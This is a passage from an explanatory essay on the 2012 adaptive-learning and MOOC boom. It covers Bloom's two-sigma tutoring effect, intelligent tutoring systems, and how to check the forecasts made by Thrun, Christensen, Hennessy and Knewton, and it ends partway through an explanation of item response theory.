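# The adaptive learning and MOOC boom of 2012 as a test of data-driven forecasts

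## Before 2011: the search for a machine that teaches as well as a tutor

The adaptive learning and MOOC boom was a wave of investment, press attention and prediction about online education that peaked around 2012. Company founders, investors and commentators expected that free web courses, and software trained on student data, would soon teach people with little help from teachers. The case is relevant to whether data and scale alone can produce a system that does a whole job, in education or in other fields. Four outcomes have to be judged separately: whether the software predicted students' answers, whether it worked without a teacher, whether students learned more, and whether the companies made money.

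A massive open online course, or MOOC, consists of videos and machine-graded exercises, is open to anyone, and often has tens of thousands of registrants. The best-known early example is the introduction to artificial intelligence that Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig opened to the public through Stanford University in autumn 2011. Adaptive learning software chooses a student's next exercise or lesson based on that student's earlier answers. For example, a student who keeps getting fraction sums wrong receives more work on common denominators, while a classmate who gets them right goes on to percentages. Knewton, a New York company founded in 2008, sold this technology to textbook publishers.

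An intelligent tutoring system is a program that follows a student's steps through a problem and gives hints, using an expert's model of the subject. The most widely used was Cognitive Tutor, a set of mathematics courses from Carnegie Learning, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. *New Potentials for Data-Driven Intelligent Tutoring System Development and Optimization* (Koedinger, Brunskill and colleagues, 2013) describes one of its algebra problems. A student filling in a table of costs over time types .13t under "Current cost", and the program immediately marks it wrong because the correct expression is .13t + 14.95. If she gets stuck later, she can click for a hint, and click again for more specific ones.

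### The two-sigma target

Researchers compare ways of teaching by effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread. If untutored students average 70 on a test with an SD of 10, an average of 72 among tutored students is an effect of 0.2 SD, and an average of 90 is an effect of 2 SD. When scores follow the normal bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and a gain of 2 SD to about the 98th. Few educational interventions come near 2 SD. *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, a 2024 Education Next article by the policy researcher Paul von Hippel, cites a review in which most interventions produced 0.1 SD or less.

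In his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, put the effect of one-to-one tutoring at two standard deviations, or 2 sigma. Since nobody could afford a tutor for every child, Bloom asked researchers to look for cheaper methods that were nearly as effective. The essay became a classic, and developers of teaching software tried to match that effect for decades.

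Nearly all the evidence came from the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to three kinds of teaching for three weeks. The younger pupils studied probability and the eighth graders cartography, subjects that Anania and Burke picked because they were new to the pupils. Some pupils had ordinary whole-class lessons. Others had whole-class lessons with mastery learning, in which a pupil who falls short on a quiz gets corrections and then a fresh quiz. The rest had a tutor instead of a class, along with the quizzes and corrections. At the end, the tutored pupils outscored the ordinary classes by about two standard deviations.

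Accounts of the pass mark differ. According to von Hippel in *Education Next*, tutored pupils needed 80 percent in Anania's study and 90 percent in Burke's. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) gives 90 percent for the tutored pupils and 80 percent for the mastery classes. It also cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which raising the mark from 80 to 90 percent made almost no difference to learning, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

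More importantly, the tutored pupils got much more than a tutor. They also had mastery learning, and pupils in the mastery classes, who had no tutor, beat the ordinary classes by more than one SD. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, divide Bloom's 2.0 into 1.2 for mastery learning and 0.8 for the tutors. Olney and colleagues, working from the two studies' averages, get 1.91 in all, with 1.06 for mastery learning and 0.85 for tutoring. Both calculations assume that the two effects add up, which nobody can check because neither Anania nor Burke ran a group with a tutor and no mastery quizzes. Tutored pupils also had about an hour more instruction a week, by Burke's account, and the tests covered only the three weeks' material, which favours a large effect. The tutors were undergraduates studying education, so the experiments don't support the idea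 that two sigma is what a master teacher achieves.

Reviews of other studies found much smaller effects from human tutoring. In 1982, two years before Bloom's essay, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik pooled 65 tutoring studies and found an average effect of about a third of an SD. Only one study reached two sigma. The average was 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the experimenters and 0.27 SD on standardized tests. A 2020 review of 96 randomized studies by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan found an average of 0.37 SD, and none of the studies reached two sigma.

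Larger tutoring programs also tend to have smaller effects. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 randomized trials of human tutoring and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. Among American programs evaluated with standardized tests, those with 400 to 999 students averaged 0.21 SD and those with 1,000 or more averaged 0.16 SD, enough to move a median student to about the 56th percentile. Kraft and his co-authors consider an effect of that size well worth having, but it is about a twelfth of what Bloom had reported, and it comes from the programs that most resemble what a school system would buy.

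### Programs that follow each step

Attempts to build a mechanical tutor are older than Bloom's essay. In the late 1960s the psychologist Richard Atkinson and the philosopher Patrick Suppes put computer tutors into school classrooms. These programs presented material in short fixed blocks, asked frequent questions and marked the answers at once. In 1970 Jaime Carbonell distinguished such programs from ones that would generate their questions and replies from an organized store of knowledge about the subject. Researchers spent the next two decades on the second kind, and by the mid-1980s they had settled on its main parts: a model of what an expert knows, a running record of what the student knows, a component that picks the next teaching move, and an interface where the student can show her working.

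Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, distinguishes intelligent tutoring systems from older programs by when they help the student. The older programs respond after the student finishes a problem. An intelligent tutoring system also helps during the problem, and it uses its estimate of the student's skills to choose the next one. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026) explains that Cognitive Tutor keeps choosing problems until the student has mastered every skill in the unit. This makes the program a mechanized form of Bloom's mastery learning.

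Most researchers believed that the older programs were worth about 0.3 SD, intelligent tutoring systems about 1, and human tutors 2. VanLehn checked this in a 2011 review of experiments. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, a talk to a symposium on online schooling, set out the averages against students who had no tutoring:

| Kind of tutoring | What the help responds to | Comparisons | Average effect (SD) |
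|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based program | The final answer | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based program | Each step the student enters | 28 | 0.76 |
| Substep-based program | The reasoning behind a step | 26 | 0.40 |
| Human tutor | Anything the student does | 10 | 0.79 |

The estimated effect of human tutoring had fallen from 2 standard deviations to 0.79, and programs that responded to each step were almost as effective. In November 2011 VanLehn gave a conference talk called *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, which asked how the programs might surpass human tutors. Once a program responded to every step, more frequent interaction did not seem to bring any further gain, which VanLehn calls an interaction plateau.

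Part of the explanation is that human tutors do less than people imagine. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, a later survey of the research, VanLehn reports that tutors rarely work out which misconception lies behind a mistake. They mostly take students through a set sequence of tasks from easy to hard, and students seldom ask them probing questions. Software can copy that routine. But VanLehn also ranks engagement as perhaps the most important factor in successful classroom teaching, and notes that students in laboratory studies nearly always do the tasks they are given, while students in classrooms often lose focus. Software that matches human tutors in an experiment may therefore not match them when nobody is in the room to keep students working.

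The evidence for parity also includes few direct comparisons. VanLehn found ten experiments that compared human tutors with step-based programs. The human tutors did better by 0.21 SD on average, and the difference was statistically reliable in three of the ten. In the fall of 2011, Olney and colleagues compared human tutors with Guru, a biology program in which an animated tutor holds a typed or spoken-style dialogue with the student. Thirty-four tenth-grade volunteers alternated weekly between Guru and human tutors who knew biology well but were not experienced at tutoring. Compared with topics the students had covered only in class, Guru's effect was 0.71 SD immediately after the session and the human tutors' was 0.66. One to two weeks later, the effects were 0.36 and 0.39. The results fit VanLehn's pattern, but the study was small and some students missed sessions as the weeks went by,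 so it cannot show whether either kind of tutoring had a small advantage.

The measured gain from tutoring software depends heavily on the choice of test, as Bloom's figure did. Kulik and Fletcher pooled 50 evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems and found a median gain of 0.66 SD over conventional teaching. Olney and colleagues split that result by type of test and found gains of 0.73 SD on tests written by researchers and 0.13 SD on standardized tests.

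Cognitive Tutor shows the same gap. Its developers' early evaluations found an average gain of about 1 SD. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews evidence for the US Department of Education, examined 27 evaluations of the high-school algebra course and accepted six, whose average effect was very close to zero. A separate review of seven studies in middle and high schools found a gain of 0.12 SD. Good teaching software existed by 2011, and in careful experiments it could rival a human tutor on the material it taught, but its effect on the broad tests that schools care about was much smaller and less certain.

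### The cost of an expert's model

By 2013 some 600,000 students a year in 2,600 American middle and high schools worked with Cognitive Tutor about two days a week, according to Koedinger and colleagues. Extending such a program to a new subject was slow because people had to write down in advance nearly everything a student might do.

The algebra course shows why. Its model of the subject consists of if-then rules. For an equation of the form a(bx + c) = d, one rule rewrites it as abx + ac = d, and another divides both sides by a. A third encodes a common mistake, abx + c = d, and comes with a message telling the student to multiply c by a as well. An author has to find and program each correct route and likely error, attach hints, and then do it again for the next kind of problem. Koedinger and colleagues write that this takes extensive programming and expertise, and often experiments with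 students. Guru's designers began by studying about 50 hours of sessions between 39 students and 10 expert tutors.

The method does not work for some subjects. In VanLehn's example, a program can check an essay answering "Why is the sky blue?" because experts can list in advance what a good answer must contain. But nobody can list the steps of a good argument about why the blues are popular, so a program could help only with the mechanics of writing that essay. VanLehn's talk rated authoring as the only large expense of a tutoring system, with no added cost per student. This makes such systems a poor fit for a small publisher but attractive to an investor who expects millions of users.

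Every student who uses a program leaves a record of answers, errors and hint requests, at no extra cost. DataShop, a public repository in Pittsburgh, already held more than 350 data sets and 90 million student actions when Koedinger and colleagues wrote. If software could extract the rules and hints from such records, the most expensive part of building a tutor might become almost free.

Early results gave reason to think that a machine could improve its teaching from its own records. Tiffany Barnes and John Stamper had built the Hint Factory, which combines earlier students' solutions to a problem into one map and uses it to suggest the best next move when a new student gets stuck. In tests on past records from a logic course, it could supply a correct next step more than 80 percent of the time, and students in a pilot study solved more proofs with its hints than without. Logic proofs suit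 this method because a computer can check each line. The idea dates back to at least 1962, when Richard Smallwood, a doctoral student of the decision theorist Ronald Howard, tested a computerized teaching machine that changed its choice of what to present next as data accumulated. A MOOC could now supply tens of thousands of students for such a system.

Researchers in the field claimed less than the founders would in 2012. Koedinger and colleagues wanted to use data to speed up the building of tutors whose design they already understood, and they wrote that better teaching would also require advances in theories of human learning. The bolder idea was that, with records from enough students, people could work out how to teach without such theories.

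Judging that version requires two more terms. The first, autonomous competence, means doing a whole job to a useful standard without anyone supplying the missing parts. Here, that means bringing a student to mastery without a teacher. Hardly any of the evidence above tests it. Cognitive Tutor filled two days of a school week, and Guru's lessons ran a week behind the biology teacher's. When VanLehn proposed adding a tutoring system to an online course, he kept the readings, the discussion forum and the final project.

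A resolvable forecast is a prediction with a date and a measure, so it can be marked true or false. For example, "By 2015, ninth graders who learn algebra from software alone will match ordinary classes on the state test" is resolvable. The claim "Software will transform education" is too vague to resolve, because no result could show that it was wrong.

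## 2011 to 2015: what was promised and who doubted it

The predictions about MOOCs grew out of the size of one class. Thrun and Norvig's Stanford course on artificial intelligence had 58,000 people signed up when the *New York Times* wrote about it, and enrollment later reached 160,000, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Change Higher Education*. Registration was free and did not commit anyone to finishing. The same autumn, Andrew Ng, another Stanford computer scientist, enrolled 100,000 people in an online course on machine learning. Harden (2013), in *The American Interest*, repeats Ng's estimate that reaching that many people through an ordinary Stanford class would take 250 years.

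The online students got no Stanford credit. In January 2012 Thrun told NPR that he wanted to build a platform that prevented cheating and helped people find better jobs (WUTC, 2012). In the same report, Stanford's dean of engineering, James Plummer, said he expected cheap online courses to have a profound effect on master's programs, for which Stanford sometimes charged $40,000 or $50,000, but little effect on demand for undergraduate degrees and doctorates. Most of the predictions that people later quoted were much broader.

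### Degrees, universities and bankruptcies

Thrun launched the online course company Udacity in February 2012 with venture capital funding. The next month *Wired* published the two predictions that critics would quote most. Ladner's blog post *The Way of the Future*, from the same month, quotes the passage. The *Wired* reporter wrote that Thrun "imagines that in 10 years, job applicants will tout their Udacity degrees" and expects that in 50 years there will be "only 10 institutions in the world delivering higher education", with Udacity perhaps among them. Both sentences are the reporter's paraphrase, but commentators soon treated them as Thrun's own words. Higher Ed Dive, summarizing an article in *The Economist*, turned the second into a prediction that only ten universities would be left.

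In June 2012 Thrun went further, telling *Forbes*, "It's pretty obvious that degrees will go away" (Anders, 2012, *How Would You Like A Graduate Degree For $100?*). He argued that a degree assumes a few years of study after high school will last a whole career, and that careers now change too much for that. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast that job applicants in 2022 would have Udacity degrees. Perhaps he meant that short credentials, earned throughout life, would replace four-year degrees, but he gave no date for the change and no way to measure it.

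Thrun also had doubts. Late in 2012 he told Smithsonian magazine that "we haven't figured out how to do it right", and he called most MOOCs boring because they were only recorded lectures.

Even sympathetic readers doubted that only ten universities would survive. Ladner, who welcomed free online degrees and expected far fewer universities by 2062, thought demand for in-person teaching would keep many more than ten open. Audrey Watters, who writes about the history of education technology, called the forecast "utterly wrong" and listed what it would require in Hack Education's *A Future With Only 10 Universities*, the notes for a talk in October 2013. About 17,000 institutions would have to shrink to ten. American states would have to stop paying for public universities, and companies or think tanks would have to take over much of the research. Above all, everyone would have to agree that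 higher education consists of delivering content.

The dispute was mainly about that last condition. Harden, writing at the start of 2013, accepted it almost entirely. He argued that the internet destroys any business that depends on selling information, as it had destroyed traditional stockbrokers, and that it would do the same to colleges. He predicted that half of the roughly 4,500 American colleges would be gone within 50 years and that "ten years from now Harvard will enroll ten million students". He conceded that information is not the same as knowledge, but cited two research programs to show that students learn well from computers. One, at Carnegie Mellon, found that students could learn the material in half the time. The other, by the research group Ithaka S+R, found that they needed 25 percent less time. Both had combined the software with ordinary classroom teaching, so neither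 supports a college without classrooms.

Daphne Koller, who founded the MOOC company Coursera with Ng, made a different case in June 2012. In her TED talk *What we're learning from online education*, Koller (2012) presented free courses from leading universities as both a service to people who could not reach one and a research tool. In its summary, TED promised an "unprecedented pool of data on how knowledge is processed". In her example, about 2,000 students gave the same wrong answer to a quiz question, and Coursera's staff used the pattern to write a message for anyone who made that mistake. She argued that such data would shift the study of learning from testing hypotheses toward mining records, and she presented personalized online teaching as an answer to Bloom's two-sigma problem.

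The example is a good one, but it also shows the argument's limit. Coursera could find this error by counting, whereas Cognitive Tutor's developers had to think of each common error in advance. Somebody still had to recognize the misconception behind the error and write the explanation.

Neither Coursera founder predicted the end of universities in these talks and interviews. Ng told Smithsonian magazine that online courses might influence universities rather than replace them, because students could watch lectures at home and use class time for discussion and exercises.

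The best-known forecasts that put a date on college closures came from Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School. His theory of disruptive innovation holds that cheap, simple products first win customers whom established firms neglect, then improve until they take over the market. In an interview with the investor Mark Suster at a gathering for entrepreneurs, described in *Clayton Christensen on Disruption at Startup Grind 2013* (2013), Christensen said that fifteen years from then "maybe half the universities will be in bankruptcy". By March 10 a teacher had left out the "maybe" in the title of a blog post, The Fischbowl's *In 15 Years Half Of U.S. Universities Will Be In Bankruptcy* (2013). The teacher recalled that Christensen had also predicted that half of all high-school courses would be online by about 2018.

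Christensen repeated the college forecast often, and its terms kept changing:

- In July 2013 he told *The Economist* that he would be "very surprised" not to see hundreds of universities in bankruptcy within ten years, an interview quoted in EDUCAUSE Review's *Clayton Christensen*. Online universities could survive a 60 percent fall in prices, he said, while a 10 percent fall would bankrupt most traditional ones.
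- Also in 2013, in the *New York Times*, he and his colleague Michael Horn predicted that "the bottom 25% of every tier" would disappear or merge in 10 to 15 years.
- In February 2014 he told *Forbes* it was "very plausible" that in 15 years half of universities would be bankrupt and facing extinction or total change. Religion & Liberty Online's *Whose Higher Ed Bubble Will Burst?* quotes this next to a warning from the dean of Berkeley's business school that half of American business schools "could be out of business" in ten years.
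- In November 2014 he still expected half to go bankrupt in the next 15 years, which moved the deadline from 2028 to 2029. EdSurge's *Clayton Christensen on Disruptions Both Personal and Business* (2014) put "Check back in 2029" at the head of its item.

The predicted share of colleges therefore ranged from a quarter to a half, and the predicted outcome ranged from bankruptcy to merger. Horn (2018), in *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?*, later explained that the failure rate he and Christensen predicted combined closures, mergers, acquisitions and bankruptcies. He also accepted several possible totals: about 2,300 four-year public and nonprofit colleges, 4,600 degree-granting colleges, or 7,000 that can receive federal student aid. A quarter could mean anywhere from 575 to 1,750 colleges.

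Horn's second clarification, which matters more for MOOCs, was that Christensen's forecast rested mainly on college finances. Colleges were discounting tuition heavily while their costs rose, and online learning added to the strain. A wave of closures could therefore prove him right without showing that online courses teach well.

### Hennessy's tsunami

In April 2012 *The New Yorker* published Ken Auletta's profile of Stanford, in which the university's president, John Hennessy, said "There's a tsunami coming." Hennessy did not say that MOOCs would sweep universities away, though many people have since quoted the line as a prediction that they would.

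The Longreads extract from Auletta's article (2012) discusses online education in general, including lower tuition and students who take courses whenever they like. *The tsunami online* (2012), in the Almanac, a local newspaper near Stanford, gives a fuller version of Hennessy's tsunami remark. He said "I can't tell you exactly how it's going to break" and that he meant to try to surf the wave. The newspaper applied the image to everything from simple video lectures to whole degrees earned online.

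People around MOOCs applied the wave image to them. Koller said that universities could let the wave crush them or surf it, a remark that the blog Apt. 11D (2012) used in May 2012 to introduce Coursera. Later that year, MIT Technology Review's *The Crisis in Higher Education* described MOOCs and immediately afterward quoted Hennessy, along with the former education secretary William Bennett, who sensed "an Athens-like renaissance".

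Hennessy's actual forecast was still bold. Rosenberger's *John L. Hennessy on 'the Coming Tsunami in Educational Technology'* summarizes Hennessy's 2012 keynote, "The Coming Tsunami in Educational Technology". He named MOOCs as one of several signs of change, along with Khan Academy's free video lessons, widespread broadband and students bored by lectures. He thought colleges could employ fewer instructors, their main expense, and warned that universities "must reduce the costs of education or risk being eliminated". He would not say how fast this would happen, and he listed grading, cheating and credentials as unsolved problems.

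By March 2015, Stanford president John Hennessy was joking about MOOCs. They "were the answer when we weren't sure what the question was", he told a meeting of college presidents, according to *Stanford president John L. Hennessy considers future of HE* (Jaschik, 2015). Hennessy said that teaching without personal contact made MOOCs cheap but also very limited, because students in a huge class differ too much in what they already know. He now favored courses built on excellent recorded lectures, with professors coaching students in the room. He thought courses that adapt to each student could be developed over the next 20 years, probably at a cost of millions of dollars each.

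### What Knewton said about its data

Coursera's founders said student data would help researchers understand learning. Jose Ferreira, Knewton's founder and chief executive, said his company had nearly achieved this. He had worked for the test-preparation company Kaplan and as a derivatives trader at Goldman Sachs. In February 2012 he told *Forbes* that Knewton collected "thousands of data points per student per day". Upbin (2012), in *Knewton Is Building The World's Smartest Tutor*, added that the software would someday predict a student's score on the SAT, the college admission test, so that nobody would have to take it.

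Seven months later Ferreira gave a much larger figure. A student "can produce millions of actionable data each day", he said in SiliconANGLE's *The Largest Data Industry Will Change Our World* (2012), about 100,000 times as much as a typical search engine user. In a talk at a US Department of Education event the same year, he claimed "more data about our students than any company has about anybody else". He said Knewton knew everything about how each student learned best and could tell, for instance, that a student learned mathematics best between 8:40 and 9:13 in the morning. The fullest transcript of the talk is in a September 2014 post, linked from downes.ca, by Philip Kerr, who writes about technology in language teaching.

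Knewton's figures are hard to reconcile. David Kuntz, its vice president of research, gave a more careful count in 2013 in The Hechinger Report's *Q&A with Knewton's David Kuntz, maker of algorithms that replace teachers*, putting the raw record at more than a million data points per student per semester. Over a 15-week semester, a million comes to about 9,500 a day, which fits the "thousands" of February 2012 but falls far short of "millions". Kuntz added that Knewton's models generated much more data from the raw record, which may account for the larger figure. How much anyone could learn from a data point depended on what it recorded, and many recorded mouse movements and key presses.

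Ferreira's forecasts of user numbers were easier to check. In the 2012 talk he said that Knewton had between 125,000 and 180,000 students, would have 650,000 by December and "next year it'll be close to 10 million", all through its partnership with the textbook publisher Pearson. A few months later, The Hechinger Report reported a figure of 500,000 students for the end of 2012 and new estimates from Knewton of more than 5 million by the end of 2013 and 15 million a year after that. The forecast for 2013 had dropped by about half, and Knewton now expected to pass 10 million in 2014. In September 2012, a SiliconANGLE interviewer asking about computing capacity assumed that millions of students already used Knewton, and Ferreira's published answer did not correct this.

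Ferreira told Time in June 2013 that "there's going to be one company in the world that does this," and he thought it would be Knewton because it was so far ahead. Each student would have a learning profile that moved with them between schools and countries, which the magazine described as a kind of permanent record that would last into employment. Knewton had stopped making its own courses and charged publishers between $100,000 and $250,000 to connect their products to its software. Under its business plan, every publisher that joined would bring more students, whose answers would improve the recommendations and attract more publishers. Ferreira hoped that one publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, would eventually bring nearly 60 million students.

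In October 2015, when Knewton opened a free version of its software to any teacher, its chief executive, Jose Ferreira, described it to NPR as "a robot tutor in the sky that can semi-read your mind" (GBH, *Meet the Mind-Reading Robo Tutor in the Sky*, 2015). He said it could measure a student's strengths and weaknesses "down to the percentile" and would always find the material "proven most effective for people just like you".

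### Who promised to do without teachers

Few founders said plainly that software would replace teachers, but the claim appeared in headlines and in critics' accounts of their work. The Hechinger Report titled its interview with Kuntz "Maker of algorithms that replace teachers", though he claimed nothing so strong in it. Powerbase, a website about lobbying, quotes an *Education Week* writer's inference from Ferreira's 2012 talk: "Clearly you do not need teachers in this scenario".

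In September 2012, Ferreira told SiliconANGLE that he wanted to solve the problem of access to education "once and for all". He said that classes for the developing world might not always have a live teacher but would still be of very high quality. He did not say how anyone would measure the quality.

In *Sebastian Thrun on the Future of Learning* (July 2013), Metz asked Thrun what technology would improve online courses. Thrun described an artificial intelligence that "sits there, watches you learn" and picks the next task, for instance by sending a student who was stuck on an equation back to fractions for a while. He thought this was "a year, at least" away. The goal was modest, since Carnegie Learning had for years sold software that chose problems by skill. Udacity's staff were still doing the job by hand, checking students' profiles and stepping in when the predictions looked bad.

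The rest of that interview shows how much human help the plan already needed. Thrun said that MOOCs commonly had completion rates of 4 or 5 percent, while Udacity's recent pilots had reached 85 percent. He attributed the difference to college credit and to mentors Udacity had hired to remind students about homework and answer their questions. Completing a course did not mean passing it, however, and San Jose State University had just suspended its Udacity courses over low pass rates. Thrun also saw almost no progress on software that could give useful comments on essays, and was content to leave that to people.

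### Twelve claims, sorted

The table groups twelve of these claims by subject. A claim is resolvable here if it is a forecast with a date and a measure, or a statement about the present that an outsider could check.

| Subject | Claim | Speaker and date | Deadline | Measure | Resolvable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Software teaches almost any subject "better and faster" than a traditional class | Knewton, as reported in 2013 | Already true | Test scores and hours of study | Partly: a trial could test one subject, but Knewton named no test |
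| Without teachers | Very good classes for poor countries, sometimes with no live teacher | Ferreira, September 2012 | None | None | No |
| Without teachers | An AI that watches a student learn and picks the next task | Thrun, July 2013 | "A year, at least" | Whether Udacity has one | No: this gives only the earliest date |
| Data | More data on students than any company has on anyone | Ferreira, 2012 | Already true | Data points | No: nobody defined a data point |
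| Data | Software knows SAT scores, so nobody takes the test | *Forbes* on Knewton, February 2012 | "Someday" | Predicted and actual scores | Partly: it has a measure and no date |
| Data | A "robot tutor" knows strengths "down to the percentile" | Ferreira, October 2015 | Already true | Estimated and actual percentiles | Partly: Knewton would have to share its estimates |
| Market | Close to 10 million students through Pearson | Ferreira, 2012 | End of 2013 | Number of students | Yes |
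| Market | One company keeps everyone's learning profile | Ferreira, June 2013 | None | Number of companies | No |
| Institutions | Job applicants tout Udacity degrees | Thrun in *Wired*, March 2012 | 2022 | None stated | Partly: one applicant or millions? |
| Institutions | Ten institutions deliver all higher education | Thrun in *Wired*, March 2012 | 2062 | Number of institutions | Yes, in 2062 |
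| Institutions | "Maybe half" of universities in bankruptcy | Christensen, early 2013 | 2028 | Share bankrupt | Partly: later versions also counted mergers |
| Institutions | Harvard enrolls ten million students | Harden, early 2013 | 2023 | Enrollment | Yes, if signing up for a free course does not count |

The three claims that clearly pass concern numbers of customers or institutions, and none would show whether anyone learned more. The two claims about working without teachers fail completely, so a reader in 2013 could not hold the founders to any forecast about whether software alone could bring a student to mastery.

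### The doubters and the replies

Researchers raised the main objections to Knewton early. In November 2012, MIT Technology Review's *Questions Surround Software that Adapts to Students* reported that nobody had yet tested the software in a controlled experiment comparing similar groups of students with and without it. In June 2013, Time found no peer-reviewed studies.

Knewton responded with its results from Arizona State University, where several thousand freshmen had taken remedial mathematics with its software in 2011. *Forbes* reported that the pass rate rose from 66 to 75 percent and withdrawals fell from 13 to 6 percent. *Time* gave the same final pass rate but a starting rate of 64 percent, and reported that the share of students dropping out fell from 15 to 7 percent. The results were encouraging, and half of the students finished four weeks early. But Arizona State had redesigned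 the whole course at the same time, so a comparison with the year before cannot separate the software's effect from that of the other changes.

Kenneth Koedinger, the Carnegie Mellon researcher whose work lay behind Cognitive Tutor, doubted that the methods of internet companies would carry over to education. He told MIT Technology Review that Google and the games company Zynga adjust their pages to get people to come back, and can see at once whether it worked. Learning shows up later and is harder to measure. Software that rewards quick progress might just make a course easier, so he saw "a real danger of optimizing for the wrong thing". Koedinger worked in the same business, and federal reviewers' poor verdict on Cognitive Tutor in high schools gave him reason for caution.

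Richard Clark, an educational psychologist at the University of Southern California, objected to Knewton's secrecy. The company said it adjusted teaching to each student but had shown nobody the evidence behind the adjustments. "If they are doing solid work, why not publish?" Clark asked. The magazine noted in Knewton's defense that the company was young and that trials take time and money. Neither Clark nor Koedinger rejected the general idea, and both thought detailed records of what students do could help settle which theories of teaching are right.

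The Hechinger Report asked Kuntz whether the data was a better guide than an experienced teacher. "One day we'll have some really good answers to that question," he said. Some of the software's recommendations had surprised teachers, who then agreed that the student needed the material. He said the software could guide students through the history of philosophy but might do less well in a course meant to teach them to argue on their feet.

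Kerr challenged the reasoning in 2014. Even if a student does score best between 8:40 and 9:13, the hour may not be the cause, and moving all her lessons to that time may do nothing. She might just have a good teacher then. Kerr also pointed out that a system that was right 90 percent of the time, which he thought optimistic, would still give millions of students bad recommendations at the scale Knewton planned. Beyond some point, he added, more data would probably not make it more accurate. He thought language learning posed a more basic problem, because there was no generally accepted theory of how people learn a second language for the data to refine.

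In September 2015 Education Week (2015) reported that Knewton had reached almost 10 million students in 20 countries since its founding. In the same article, Cable Green of Creative Commons, which promotes free licenses for teaching materials, saw a "red flag" in any company that made claims about the value of learning resources without letting the public see the basis for them.

A month later Michael Feldstein, a consultant who co-founded the education blog e-Literate, told NPR that Ferreira was "selling snake oil". He argued that a teacher sees a student's face and hears her comments, while Knewton had little more than clicks and answers to multiple-choice questions. Feldstein thought tools like Knewton's could still be very helpful, but he objected to their being presented as magic.

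Ferreira replied that he wanted to support teachers. He said that technology had filled operating rooms over a century without replacing doctors, and that a teacher who used to stay up until midnight planning lessons could now press a few buttons and get the best material. That is a much weaker claim than a robot tutor in the sky. It also needs a different test, which is whether a class learns more with a teacher and the software than with a teacher alone.

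EdSurge's *What Knewton Does—and Doesn't—Know* (2015) sided with Feldstein. It recalled a project Ferreira had announced in 2012 to bring Knewton's software to young people in prison. In January 2015 he had conceded that the project never started, because larger opportunities with Houghton Mifflin had taken its place. The article also repeated Feldstein's request to the company: "Explain what the damned thing does in clear, concrete, and straightforward language".

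## How the adaptive software worked and what its data were

Knewton's engine ran inside publishers' courses and recommended which of their readings, videos and exercises a student should do next. In a presentation to the web standards body W3C, Knewton (2014) called this service an "intelligence layer" and left the content and look of each course to the publisher. To make a recommendation, the engine needed content sorted by concept, a map of which concepts depend on which, an estimate of what the student already knew, and a rule for picking the next item.

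### Tags, a map and a goal

According to NYC Data Science Academy's *Knewton Adaptive Learning* (2015), an account of a talk by the Knewton data scientist Chaitanya Ekanadham, Knewton began work with each new publisher by organizing its textbook material into a graph of related concepts. Subject experts sorted the material into these concepts. In an algebra book, "two-step equations" might be one concept, covering a short reading, a video and thirty exercises. Each item also had a label for whether it taught or tested the concept.

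The experts then marked each concept's prerequisites, the concepts a student must master first. One-step equations, for example, are a prerequisite for two-step equations. Knewton called the resulting network its Knowledge Graph, and its links could cross subjects. In Korte's interview *5 Q's for Knewton Data Science Director George Davis*, Davis gives the example of a student who does badly on mathematical word problems because she reads poorly. The engine might suggest that she work on syntax and vocabulary.

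Tagging questions by concept took far less labor than programming the rules of Cognitive Tutor, but it revealed less about students' mistakes. An engine that records only each question's concept and whether the student answered correctly can detect that she is weak on two-step equations, but not that she forgot to subtract 2 from both sides.

In Knewton's scheme, a teacher or administrator also had to set the goal by choosing the concepts to learn, the target score and the due date, and the engine then searched for a route to it. The engine's control over the course varied by product. In what Knewton called "managed adaptivity", its recommendations decided everything the student saw. Other products gave students extra work after an assignment, or an optional study plan alongside an ordinary course. A college that "used Knewton" might therefore have let the engine sequence a whole course or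 only supplement the homework.

### Estimating ability from right and wrong answers

In an undated white paper, Knewton introduced the problem of estimation by asking which of two fourth graders knows more when both get nine out of ten on the same test, but one misses an easy question and the other a hard one.

Knewton's tool for such questions was item response theory (IRT), a method that testing companies had used for decades. IRT predicts a correct answer from a student's ability and a question's difficulty. The teaching notes *Module 3 Item Response Theory and ELO* give the simplest version, the one-parameter model:

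P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

P(correct) is the probability that the student gets the question right, θ (theta) is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. The probability is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, 0.73 when ability is one point higher, and 0.27 when it is one point lower.

Since θ and b are unknown at the start, the software searches for the values that make the recorded answers most probable, across all students and questions at once. Only the difference between θ and b affects the prediction, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Wilson, Karklin and colleagues (2016) fix the scale by assuming that abilities and difficulties each follow a bell curve around zero in *Back to the basics*, a paper written mostly by Knewton researchers.

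The one-parameter model gives the two fourth graders the same ability. Its best estimate is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number, so for students who take the same test, the estimate depends only on how many questions they get right. Separating the two requires a richer model. The white paper mentions two further properties of a question, "guessability" and discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones. The simple formula is most useful when students answer different questions. Suppose two students each get five out of ten, one on questions of difficulty −1 and the other on questions of difficulty +1. The model estimates their abilities as −1 and +1, even though their percentages are the same.

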